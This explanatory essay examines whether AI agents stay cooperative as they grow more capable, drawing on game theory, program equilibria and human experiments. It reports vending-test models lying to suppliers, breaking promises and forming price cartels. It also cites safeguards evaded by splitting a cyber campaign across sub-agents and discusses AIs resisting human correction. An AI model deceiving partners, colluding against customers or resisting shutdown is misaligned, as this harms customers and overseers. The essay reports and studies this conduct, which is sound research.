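# Do AI agents keep their cooperative properties as they become more capable?

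## What are cooperative properties, and what would it mean to gain them and never lose them?

AI agents are AI systems that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. They increasingly interact with other agents, for example when they bargain over prices, work on shared code or compete for customers. Researchers in cooperative AI study how agents can reach outcomes that suit everyone involved, and which features of an agent make those outcomes likely. Some hopes about advanced AI depend on these features only growing as agents become more powerful.

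Andon Labs is a company that has AI agents run simulated and real businesses. Its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a test in which a language model starts with $500 and a single vending machine and tries to earn as much as possible over a simulated year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, about 50% more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It was also the first GPT model that the company had seen lie to suppliers, and it sold stock that it had promised to pull from sale. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games against rival machines. Its successor, Opus 5.5, joined no cartels, although it weighed up the idea some thirty times before deciding against it. In games without rivals, Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5 had ($9,235 against $11,182). Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers. In one run, it was paying $1.35 per soda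 but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the false price.

Whether the newer models cooperate better depends on what counts as cooperation. Sellers in a cartel cooperate at their customers' expense, so a model that refuses to join one cooperates less with its rivals but treats everyone else better. Earnings from a vending machine measure skill at one business, which is not the same as capability across many tasks. The highest earner, GPT-6 Astra with $15,515, never lied, so success did not require dishonesty.

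### Capability, propensity and outcome

A cooperative property is a feature of an agent that, other things equal, makes mutually beneficial outcomes with other agents more likely. Some cooperative properties are capabilities, things the agent can do, such as working out what another agent wants. Others are propensities, things the agent tends to do when it has a choice, such as keeping a promise that now goes against its interests. "General capability" means an agent's overall strength across tasks.

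The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in this area, makes the same distinction between propensities and capabilities in its calls for proposals. *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* gives punitiveness as an example of a propensity that can support cooperation in one context and feed conflict in another. In *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, the Foundation warns that many capabilities are dual-use. For example, insight into a counterpart's preferences can help an honest negotiator or a swindler.

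The distinction also has a mathematical form, which Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, adapted from the theory of educational testing. For a capability, let θ be the agent's level and b the difficulty of a task. The probability of success is then

σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1, and the positive number a sets how steeply it climbs. An agent whose level equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and a higher level always helps. For a propensity, a task has a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂, and the probability of success is proportional to

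σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ)).

The first factor shrinks when the agent has too little of the tendency, and the second shrinks when it has too much, so the agent is likely to succeed only within a middle range. The paper's example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, with expected values of $10, $15 and $5. A reckless agent tries for the $500, an over-cautious one takes the $10, and only a moderately risk-averse one picks the best option, the 50% chance of $30. Many cooperative traits plausibly work this way. For example, an agent can forgive broken agreements too rarely or too readily. Having more of such a trait therefore may not make an agent more cooperative, regardless of how the trait changes as agents become more capable.

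Outcomes are distinct from an agent's cooperative properties because they depend on everyone present and on the setting. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) attributes the extent of cooperation to how much agents want to cooperate and how much access they have to the preconditions for it. A poor joint result does not show which of the two was missing. In *CooperBench* (2026), for example, agents working together did much worse than a single agent with the same total workload. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) separated the causes in a setting where agents lost nothing by helping others. Some models understood the task but still withheld help, and tiny incentives changed their behaviour. Others struggled with execution, and explicit protocols helped them.

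### Twenty-seven properties in five clusters

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, by Cecilia Elena Tilli, lists 27 properties that help predict how interactions between agents turn out. The list grew out of a workshop at a 2025 retreat of researchers from universities and industry.

| Cluster | Properties | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental motivational drivers | 5 | Altruism (benefiting others at a material cost to oneself); positional preferences (spite, or a wish to end up ahead of others) |
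| Modelling itself and others | 4 | Theory of mind (predicting what others want and how they will respond); assessing whether others deserve trust |
| Communication and commitments | 6 | Credibility (giving others good reason to believe a message); trustworthiness (keeping commitments even at a cost); deception |
| Normative intelligence and behaviour | 5 | Normative competence (recognising the norms in force); normative compliance (following them); sanctioning third parties who break them |
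| Strategic intelligence and behaviour | 7 | Goal-directedness; searching for changes that help some and hurt nobody; exploitability (how easily others can take advantage of the agent) |

The list includes deception and spite, and Tilli doesn't claim that any property on it is desirable in itself, because that depends on the agent's other properties and on the context in which it is deployed. For example, credibility lets partners rely on promises they could not otherwise accept if the agent keeps its word, but it also makes threats work if the agent is disposed to coercion. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes settings where people want agents to cooperate, such as team games, from settings where they want them to compete, such as markets. A habit of seeking joint gains with whoever is nearby is welcome in a team, but among sellers it can lead to price cartels like those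 that Opus 5 proposed or joined.

Many entries can describe either a capability or a propensity. Tilli gives the example of deception, since an agent may be able to deceive without tending to do so. The entries also depend on one another. Credible communication depends largely on the ability to model the listener, and trustworthiness can depend on consistency. A single entry may also cover different dispositions, since one agent may follow a norm to avoid the penalty for breaking it while another follows it regardless. An agent may also show a property in one group and lack it in another. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, a workshop version of the proposal, distinguishes individual properties, which an observer can see in an isolated agent, from interactive ones, which appear only in relation to other agents. A claim that an agent "is trustworthy" is incomplete unless it specifies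 towards whom and in what situation.

### Two games and two concepts

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating but all are worse off if nobody cooperates. The smallest example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players, A and B, each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

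| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A does better by defecting in both cases, and the same is true for B. Two players who each maximise their own payoff therefore get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

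Mutual defection is an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no party gains by changing its own strategy alone, because a player who switches to cooperation drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can go from 3 to 5 by defecting. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Moving from (1, 1) to (3, 3) is a Pareto improvement, but moving from (1, 1) to (5, 0) is not, because B loses. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) uses a closely related idea to define costly conflict between artificial general intelligences (AGIs), hypothetical systems with broad abilities at or above human level. It calls a conflict costly if there is another outcome that all the agents involved prefer. Mutual defection is costly in this sense because both players prefer mutual cooperation.

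The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Suppose four players each have 10 tokens and can put any number into a common pot. The organiser doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four. If everyone contributes everything, the pot of 40 becomes 80 and each player ends with 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 10. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the pot of 30 becomes 60, each player receives 15, and the free rider ends with 25. Each token a player contributes returns only half a token to that player, so each player does best by contributing nothing, whatever the others do. In equilibrium, nobody contributes and all four end with half of what they could have had.

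Greater skill alone does not lead players to cooperate in either game, because a player who computes the equilibrium correctly and cares only about its own payoff in a single round has a reason to defect. Always cooperating also works poorly, since a player who does so gets 0 against one who always defects. The Cooperative AI Foundation therefore distinguishes cooperativeness from pure altruism and looks for propensities that produce mutual benefit even when some other agents are exploiters. Tilli doubts that toy versions of these games, with current language models as players, are robust evidence about advanced agents, but the games are precise enough to define the concepts.

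### The monotonicity assumption

Let c stand for an agent's general capability and P(c) for the level of some cooperative property in an agent of that capability. The monotonicity assumption for P is the claim that

if c′ > c, then P(c′) ≥ P(c).

The inequality is weak, so the property can stay flat as capability rises, but it cannot fall. A single genuine decrease would refute the claim.

The notation gives each level of capability a single value of P, but Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that systems with similar capability profiles can differ in their propensities, and that these differences predictably affect performance. In the vending test, GPT-6 Sol earned 93% of what GPT-6 Astra earned, but only Sol lied. Specifying a path along which capability rises makes the assumption definite, and at least four paths are of interest.

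The most familiar path to greater capability is from one model release to the next. Other things also change between releases, including the training data and the behaviour that the developer rewards, so greater capability may not be the cause of a decline in cooperative properties, and an improvement may result from the developer's choices.

A second version of the assumption concerns a single model during training. Developers save copies of the model at intervals, and each later, more capable copy must have at least as much of the property as the one before it. Whether this holds depends largely on what the training rewards. Tilli expects that fine-tuning for helpful and harmless behaviour mainly steers the propensities of current models, and regards those propensities as a weak guide to future agents trained for other purposes.

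A model can also become more capable without further training if it is given more time to think. Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and they often perform better when they think for longer. This version of the assumption requires that longer thinking not make the model less cooperative. Comparing the same model at different thinking times isolates the effect of capability better than comparing releases does, because what the model has learned stays the same.

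The last path is through successors that an agent helps to design, train or choose. Here a property can affect its own survival, since an agent that values keeping promises has some reason to build a successor that keeps them, while an agent that has lost this value has less reason to restore it. Small risks of losing the property also compound over many handovers. If each handover had an independent 99% chance of preserving a property, the chance of it surviving a hundred handovers would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

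One version can hold while another fails. Suppose an older model cooperates in 60% of cases after brief thought and 50% after long thought, while a newer model cooperates in 80% and 70%. Cooperation is higher in the newer model at both settings, but it falls with more thinking time in both models. A result about one path is at best indirect evidence about another.

All four versions describe how a property changes as capability rises, which is a separate question from how high it ends up. A property that measures 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9 at four rising levels of capability violates the assumption but finishes high, while one that measures 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.20 satisfies it but finishes low. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* credits the researcher Allan Dafoe with the name "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for the claim that sufficiently advanced AI will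 be extremely capable at cooperating with other advanced AIs. That claim is about where cooperation ends up, so it could be true even if cooperation collapsed for a while at some intermediate level of capability. How much such a dip would matter depends on whether agents make irreversible decisions during it.

### Where capability, propensity and outcome part ways

Dafoe's hypothesis is also about capability, and the assumption can hold for a capability but fail for a related propensity. Suppose an agent can at first tell what its partner needs in 50% of cases, and acts on that knowledge for their joint benefit in 80% of those. As it grows stronger, it can tell in 90% of cases but acts for their joint benefit in only 40% of those. The partner now gets useful help in 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of cases, down from 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%, even though the agent's ability to tell what its partner needs has nearly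 doubled.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that in an earlier vending run, Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, and later moved towards similar coordination anyway. In Tilli's terms, the model had normative competence but did not maintain normative compliance. A single model cannot establish a trend, but this case shows that a high score on competence does not guarantee compliance.

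Preferences can block cooperation more thoroughly than this. Better bargaining, auditing and commitment help agents that would all prefer some peaceful outcome if they could find and trust it. But a sufficiently spiteful agent, which counts another's loss as its own gain, may prefer conflict to every outcome its opponent would accept. More capability then can't help them find a peaceful outcome they both prefer, because none exists. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* treats this as a separate route to conflict, in which conflict is not costly by the agents' own standards.

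Outcomes can even worsen when every single property improves. Take two coding agents that need to change the same file. If exactly one of them gives way, the work goes through. If neither does, their edits collide, and if both do, nobody makes the change. Let p and q be the probabilities that the first and the second agent give way, independently of each other. The chance of success is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

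With p = q = 0.3, the probability of success is 0.42. Raising p alone to 0.9 increases it to 0.66, and raising q alone has the same effect. So each agent's willingness to give way is a cooperative property by the definition above, because it makes a good outcome more likely when nothing else changes. But raising both to 0.9 reduces the probability of success to 0.18. Giving way more often helps only if the other agent gives way less than half the time, and other things don't stay equal when a general improvement in agents changes both at once.

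Something similar happens with safeguards. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concludes that safety properties often fail to compose, so a group of agents can lack a property that its members have. In one incident, a hacking group got around safeguards by splitting a cyber campaign among several sub-agents.

A similar problem can arise within a single agent when two of its properties conflict, meaning that strengthening one weakens the other or cancels its effect. Properties with opposite-sounding names don't necessarily conflict. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats cooperativeness (a preference for joint outcomes) and competitiveness (a preference for relative advantage) as separate tendencies, and an agent can be high on both, as a good player in a team sport is. Persuasiveness and credibility are more likely to conflict.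 An agent may stay as truthful as ever, but as it becomes more persuasive, listeners have reason to discount what it says, and its honesty then no longer helps anyone reach an agreement. A test of honesty alone would show no decline in such an agent, and the monotonicity assumption would hold for honesty even though its benefit had gone.

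## Why might stronger agents be expected to cooperate better?

The simplest reason is that conflict wastes resources, and a capable agent should find a way to avoid that. Suppose two AIs, A and B, dispute a resource worth 100. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.7, and each side loses 10 whoever wins. A's expected gain from fighting is 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60, and B's is 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20. Any division that gives A between 60 and 80, and B the rest, leaves both better off than fighting.

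Weaker agents could fail to agree on one of these divisions because they disagree about the odds. If A puts its own chance of winning at 0.9 while B puts A's chance at 0.5, A will accept no less than 80 and B no less than 40, and no division of 100 satisfies both. Better forecasting, or an exchange of private information, would bring their estimates together. They might also fail because neither trusts the other to honour a deal, and better means of commitment would help them do so.

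Dafoe's super-cooperative AGI hypothesis takes this reasoning to its limit by predicting that very advanced AIs will be excellent at cooperating with each other. Clifton and colleagues, who report the hypothesis from private communication with Dafoe, identify two ways AGIs could still end up in conflict. Either no outcome exists that all of them prefer to conflict, or they are capable enough to get into a costly conflict but not to avoid it. The hypothesis rules out only the second. Clifton and colleagues accept that commitment and disclosure would remove some causes of conflict, but see fundamental computational obstacles to both. Some conflicts would remain even with perfect commitment and disclosure. For example, A and B might insist on incompatible demands of 75 and 35, although each would accept less rather than fight.

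### More options and better information

A stronger agent can do everything a weaker one can, and Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) note in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that more options generally do not hurt a player. Similarly, the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision an agent makes alone. Skyrms sets out the proof and its assumptions in *The Value of Knowledge*.

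Suppose an agent runs a farm and must plant rice or millet. The season will be wet with probability 0.6 and dry with probability 0.4. Rice earns 100 in a wet season and nothing in a dry one, while millet earns 20 in a wet season and 80 in a dry one. Without further information, the agent expects 60 from rice and 44 from millet, so it plants rice. Now it gets a free forecast that is right 75% of the time in either kind of season. The table splits each crop's expected earnings by forecast.

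| | Rice | Millet |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecast says wet** | 45 | 17 |
| **Forecast says dry** | 15 | 27 |
| **Total** | 60 | 44 |

An agent without the forecast has to pick one column, and the better column is worth 60. An agent with the forecast can pick the larger number in each row, which gives 45 + 27 = 72. A perfect forecast would give 92. In general, if g(k, j) is the entry for forecast k and action j, then

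Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j),

because choosing separately in each row can never do worse than choosing one column for all rows. David Blackwell's theorem, from the early 1950s, compares whole sources of information. If adding random noise to one source produces another, then anyone who maximises expected value does at least as well with the first source, whatever the decision. Noise can turn the perfect forecast into the 75% one, so the perfect forecast is at least as good for every farmer and every crop.

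Good's proof assumes that gathering the information does not itself change the situation. Skyrms gives the example of an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and uses it up by lighting it to check. The assumption can also fail when other agents are involved, because they may act differently once they know what the agent has learned. In games, extra information can leave everyone worse off. Extra options can also hurt an agent, because a partner may refuse to deal with it if it is able to cheat. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss disarmament, in which players take turns giving up options, each verifying the other's last step before taking the next.

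Even where the theorem holds, it concerns the agent's own expected payoff, not cooperation. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, a self-interested player who learns the other's choice in advance defects whatever that choice is. A stronger agent could copy a weaker agent's cooperative behaviour, but this ability doesn't give it a reason to cooperate.

### Cooperation between programs that read each other

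Advanced AIs might be able to show each other how they work, which could make cooperation possible even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that, instead of choosing actions directly, A and B each submit a computer program that reads the other program's text and then cooperates or defects. As before, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a very simple program that cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

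If both players submit this program, the texts match, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If A submits a different program, the texts no longer match, so B's program defects. A then gets 1 if its new program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Both are worse than 3, so A has no reason to switch, and the same is true for B. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium when players choose programs, though not when they choose actions. Comparing texts also avoids an endless loop, since two programs that each began by running the other would never finish.

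This equilibrium is fragile, because any difference between the two texts leads to mutual defection, and AIs built for different purposes are unlikely to share all their code. Researchers have since designed more robust programs. Some cooperate if they can prove that the opponent will cooperate too. Another, called ϵGroundedFairBot, cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, such as 1%, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its action. When two copies meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends after 100 runs on average, and both cooperate. A program that always defects gets 5 from ϵGroundedFairBot in 1% of cases and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.04, so its owner would have done better with a program that cooperates.

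*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves a much more general result about conditional commitments, which are commitments whose content depends on what the other parties have committed to. In its example, divorcing spouses can each hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible ones cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else. If the spouses face a prisoner's dilemma, hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, and two flexible lawyers cooperate. The theorem shows that in any two-player game with finitely many strategies, suitable commitment devices let the players reach in equilibrium any feasible pair of expected payoffs that gives each of them at least what it could secure on its own. Each player can still choose to play the original game without committing.

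Conditional promises can contradict each other. If two shops each promise to undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by having each device respond to the opponent's device rather than to the action it produces. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the result to players with private information, who reveal it on the condition that the others do too.

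Kalai and colleagues caution that their devices are mathematical constructs that may not be natural in practice. An AI that receives another's code must also verify that its counterpart will actually run that code. A more capable AI may be better at verifying this, but it may also be better at faking it, and the theorem does not show which effect is stronger. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, since neither player gains by changing its program when the other's always defects. Conditional commitment therefore makes good outcomes possible but does not guarantee them, and agents that commit separately may make incompatible commitments.

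Copies of the same AI might cooperate without reading each other's code. An AI that faces a near-copy of itself can reason that the copy will probably choose as it does, and that mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether this is a good reason to cooperate. Evidential decision theory favours cooperating, because it judges an action by the outcomes one should expect if one takes it. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes, and it favours defecting because neither copy's choice affects the other's. So two equally capable AIs could treat their copies differently if they follow different decision theories.

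### Merging and other cheap forms of coordination

In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared AIs with companies. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade, but then they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they will miss some deals because one side knows things the other does not. They can also merge, which avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to keep everyone inside the company working towards its goals. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive for AIs, which could create a third AI to act for both.

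Dai later drew two consequences from this idea in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. First, if AIs can merge by combining their utility functions (numerical scores for how much they value each outcome), they may not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so humans could not rely on being protected by the same laws. Second, a safe AI has to remain competitive, and coordinating with other AIs may be a large part of competitiveness, but an AI that allows humans to shut it down or change it could apparently not merge with one that does not. If Dai is right, competition would favour AIs that humans cannot correct.

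One reader objected that bargaining over how to divide the gains is a major obstacle for humans and would remain one for AIs. Merging does not remove it. Suppose a merged AI maximises the equally weighted sum of its two parents' utility functions. It has 100 units of some resource, and each unit can add either 1 to the first parent's score or 2 to the second's. The merged AI spends all 100 units on the second parent's goal, and the first parent gets nothing. If the first parent's weight is more than two thirds, all 100 units go to its goal instead. The parents therefore have to settle the terms before they merge.

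Dai replied that enforcing deals is usually the bigger problem, and gave the example of large companies, where shirking and office politics persist although everyone might prefer to end them. In the dispute between A and B at the start of this section, if the resource can't be divided, they could avoid the cost of fighting by drawing lots, with a 70% chance of A winning. But the loser would get nothing by accepting the result and could expect 60 (if A) or 20 (if B) from a fight, so the lottery works only if something binds the loser to the result.

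Another objection was that AIs built from neural networks may have no explicit utility function to extract and combine. Dai expected that AIs whose goals are easy to extract would outcompete the rest. Coordination could even be harder for AIs than for people. Humans have bodies, which makes it hard to hide after breaking a deal, whereas a program might copy itself elsewhere. AIs could also vary more than humans in their goals and ways of thinking, which would make it harder for them to predict each other.

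Dai's more general argument does not depend on merging. Designers, or competition among AIs, can produce a much wider range of minds than biological evolution did. Some of those minds will be far better at coordinating than humans are, and this advantage will help them spread. A reader answered that evolution also rewards organisms that enjoy the benefits of cooperation without contributing. Dai had in mind cooperation backed by some mechanism that makes it mutual, so the argument depends on AIs having such mechanisms before free riders outcompete the cooperators. The argument is also about which AIs survive, so it allows individual AIs to become less cooperative as they become more capable.

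### Keeping cooperative goals

Cooperative traits can last through selection between AIs, and they might also last because agents protect them. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that agents with almost any goal have reason to preserve it. An agent judges a proposed change to its goals by its current goals, and a future version with different goals would usually do less to achieve them. The same reasoning applies to cooperative goals, such as keeping promises. The monotonicity assumption allows a property to stay the same as capability grows, so an agent that controls its own successors would satisfy it by preserving its cooperative properties perfectly.

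The goal-preservation argument applies to what an agent values for its own sake, but many cooperative habits may be means to an end. An agent that keeps its promises only because a good reputation is profitable has no reason to keep them once it is powerful enough not to need the reputation, and it can stop without changing its goals. Agents also have as much reason to preserve spite as kindness, so goal preservation would entrench whatever an agent valued when it became able to protect its values.

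An agent may sometimes gain by changing its goals. Others are more likely to believe its promises if they can see that it now values keeping promises for its own sake. Its threats also become more believable if others can see that it values carrying them out. An agent whose developers continue to train it may have no control over its goals.

### Coercive skills and cooperative skills

If stronger agents become better at both cooperating and coercing, the overall effect depends on how the two gains compare. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) propose in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to benefit people overall. They argue this partly because mutual gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, much as two chess players who both train hardly change their odds against each other. Cooperative skills, by contrast, add to one another,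 and each agent has an interest in helping others cooperate better.

In a toy model, two agents with skill levels s and t produce a joint gain of s × t and split it equally. The more skilled agent also uses coercion to take from the other an amount equal to their difference in skill. The table shows each agent's total payoff.

| Skill levels | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
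| 3 and 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 and 1 | 3.5 | −0.5 |

When both agents improve, coercion cancels out and the joint gain grows ninefold. When only the first improves, the joint gain still triples, but the second agent ends up worse off than before. The proposal therefore depends heavily on capabilities being widely shared, and AI capabilities may not spread evenly.

Dafoe and colleagues offer the idea as a hypothesis and say the argument works best for coercion that only transfers wealth. For destructive coercion, they cite deterrence, noting that leaders with nuclear weapons have greatly moderated their aggression towards each other. This restraint depends on deterrence continuing to work, and a single failure could outweigh many years of gains. They also cite history, in which larger cooperative structures, from multicellular organisms to states, seem to have done better than smaller parasitic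 ones.

Dafoe and colleagues also recognise that many cooperative skills are dual-use, so they ask whether some favour cooperation more than coercion. One candidate is communication that a listener can ignore if it turns out to be harmful. If such skills exist, whether stronger agents cooperate better depends on which skills grow, and greater overall capability does not determine which ones do.

### Evidence from people

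Studies of people partly test whether greater ability goes with more cooperation. *Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (Jones, 2008) combined results from repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at many universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5–8% more often for every 100-point increase in their school's average score on the SAT, an American university admissions test. The study compares schools, which differ in many ways besides their students' test scores.

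In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) ran a more direct test. They gave university students a reasoning test and, two days later, put high and low scorers in separate sessions without telling them why. In the main experiment, pairs of students played a prisoner's dilemma in which each earned 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12. After each round, the pair had a 75% chance of playing another round together; otherwise, they moved on to new partners. Across all versions of the experiment, 792 people took part.

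Both groups began with similar rates of cooperation. Over the session, cooperation rose to between 80% and 90% among the high scorers but stayed at about 40% among the low scorers. Proto and colleagues attribute much of the difference to lapses in carrying out a strategy. Low scorers were more likely to defect right after a round of mutual cooperation, which gained them 2 points immediately but risked lower payoffs in later rounds. In the stag hunt, where abandoning mutual cooperation brings no immediate gain, both groups soon cooperated and kept doing so.

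The advantage largely disappeared when the researchers lowered the chance of another round to 50%, which cut the expected number of further rounds from three to one. Apart from one unusual session, both groups then cooperated at similarly low rates. Cooperation was still an equilibrium, because a player who defected against a partner sure to retaliate would gain 2 points and then lose 23 in each later round. Even so, the high scorers mostly failed to reach that equilibrium.

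Intelligence may also affect cooperation when people meet only once. Proto and colleagues cite a trust game by Burks and colleagues (2009), in which one player decides how much money to send to another, who then decides how much to return. Players with higher test scores sent more. When they moved second, they returned more to generous partners and less to ungenerous ones.

What players know about each other can reverse the effect. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that revealing players' intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because more intelligent players had less trust in partners who were less able. AIs that can estimate each other's capabilities could face the same problem, especially when strong and weak models interact. But the human results cover a narrow range of ability, and people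 share social instincts and an upbringing that AIs may lack.

Proto and colleagues also asked players about their motives. High and low scorers did not differ significantly in how far they cooperated because it felt right or because it made them feel good. The high scorers seem to have been better at getting the benefits of cooperation, but no more inclined to cooperate for its own sake. Most of the theoretical arguments also don't show that stronger agents would be more inclined to cooperate. Clifton and colleagues describe cooperative AI as helping agents to cooperate more effectively with their preferences held fixed, and the arguments from information, readable programs and merging all concern what agents with given preferences could achieve. Omohundro's argument does concern agents' inclinations, but it implies that agents would protect uncooperative goals as well as cooperative ones.

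The most far-reaching arguments apply to agents that are already very advanced. Clifton and colleagues warn that earlier, while several AIs are still competing for power, adopting the tools of cooperation may be risky. For example, an AI that opens its code to inspection could expose its weaknesses to a rival that has not done the same. AIs might also lock in designs that prevent them from sharing information or making credible commitments, and becoming more intelligent later would not necessarily undo that choice.

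## Can more foresight or information destroy cooperation?

In the experiments by Proto and colleagues, the students never knew which round with a partner would be the last, so defecting always risked losing future gains. When players know which round is the last, better reasoning can make them cooperate less. Game theorists have found several cases like this, in which agents all end up worse off after becoming more capable, even though their goals stay the same and they make no mistakes.

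### Ten rounds with a known end

Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma exactly ten times. As before, each player earns 3 in a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. Both play grim trigger, which means they cooperate until the other player defects and then defect in every later round. They cooperate throughout and earn 30 each.

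A player who can tell when round ten has come can do better by defecting in it. This earns 5 instead of 3, raising the total to 32, and the other player has no later round in which to retaliate. But the other player can work this out too, and if both defect in round ten, each ends with 28. Now nothing deters them from defecting in round nine, since both will defect in round ten whatever happens. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to round eight and so on back to round one.

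If both players start defecting in round k, each earns

3(k − 1) + (11 − k) = 2k + 8.

| Both start defecting in | Points each |
|---|---|
| No round | 30 |
| Round 10 | 28 |
| Round 9 | 26 |
| Round 5 | 18 |
| Round 1 | 10 |

A player who starts defecting one round before the other gains 2 points, and the other loses 3. Once both start a round earlier, each is 2 points worse off than before. Each further step of reasoning is a correct response to what the other player is about to do, but an agent that reasons one step back defects only in round ten, while one that reasons ten steps back never cooperates.

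The same kind of unravelling can happen in a game that agents play only once. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of a traveller's dilemma in which two AI agents each supply one part of a service. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as its weaker part. An agent's payoff is the quality of the service, plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower quality. If both choose the same quality, they split the bonus. If both choose 7, each gets 9. But an agent that expects the other to choose 7 can get 10 by choosing 6, the other then does better by choosing 5, and so on. In the only equilibrium, both choose 0 and get 2 each. With a finer quality scale, the same reasoning applies even when the bonus is a tiny part of the payoff, so agents that care almost entirely about quality can still end up choosing 0.

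### Agents too simple to count

To use backward induction in a repeated game, an agent must keep track of the rounds. Game theorists often model a limited agent as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Each state prescribes a move, and the other player's move determines which state comes next. Grim trigger needs two states, one for cooperating and one for punishing. An automaton that cooperates with a cooperative partner for nine rounds and defects in the tenth needs ten states to count the rounds.

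If both players are automata with two to nine states, grim trigger on both sides is an equilibrium. If an automaton of that size has not defected against a cooperative partner by round nine, it will not do so in round ten either. Defecting for the first time in round nine earns 24 + 5 + 1 = 30, no better than cooperating throughout. With ten states, however, an automaton can play any fixed sequence of ten moves. In every equilibrium without randomisation, both players then defect in all ten rounds and earn 10 each.

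Randomisation makes cooperation much more robust. The game theorist Abraham Neyman showed in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) that selfish players can cooperate despite a known end if there is some limit, possibly a very large one, on the complexity of their strategies. Neyman's survey *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* gives the exact bounds. Let T be the number of rounds, and let m₁ and m₂ be the largest numbers of states that the two players' automata may have. For every positive integer k there is a number T₀ such that, if T ≥ T₀ and

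T^(1/k) ≤ min(m₁, m₂) ≤ max(m₁, m₂) ≤ T^k,

then the game has an equilibrium, in which players may randomise, with an average payoff per round within 1/k of the payoff from mutual cooperation. Take k = 3 and a million rounds, and suppose that this is long enough for the theorem to apply. The limits can then lie anywhere between 100 and 10¹⁸ states, and the players can still average at least 2⅔ points per round.

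These automata may have far more states than they need to count to a million, so something else must stop them from defecting at the end. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) explain that the players begin with random moves they must remember, which takes up many of their states. Halpern and Pass doubt that such complicated strategies explain why people cooperate. In *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mor and Rosenschein object that any noise would break a pattern designed to exhaust a machine's memory.

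Neyman shows that for some constant c, automata with at least e^(cT) states in a T-round game have the same equilibria as unlimited players, so both always defect. But *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* extends the cooperative result to pairs in which only one automaton has a polynomial or subexponential limit on its number of states, as long as both have at least T states. A very strong agent and a more limited one could therefore still cooperate. None of these theorems guarantees that they will, since mutual defection is an equilibrium for automata of every size.

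### When thinking has a price

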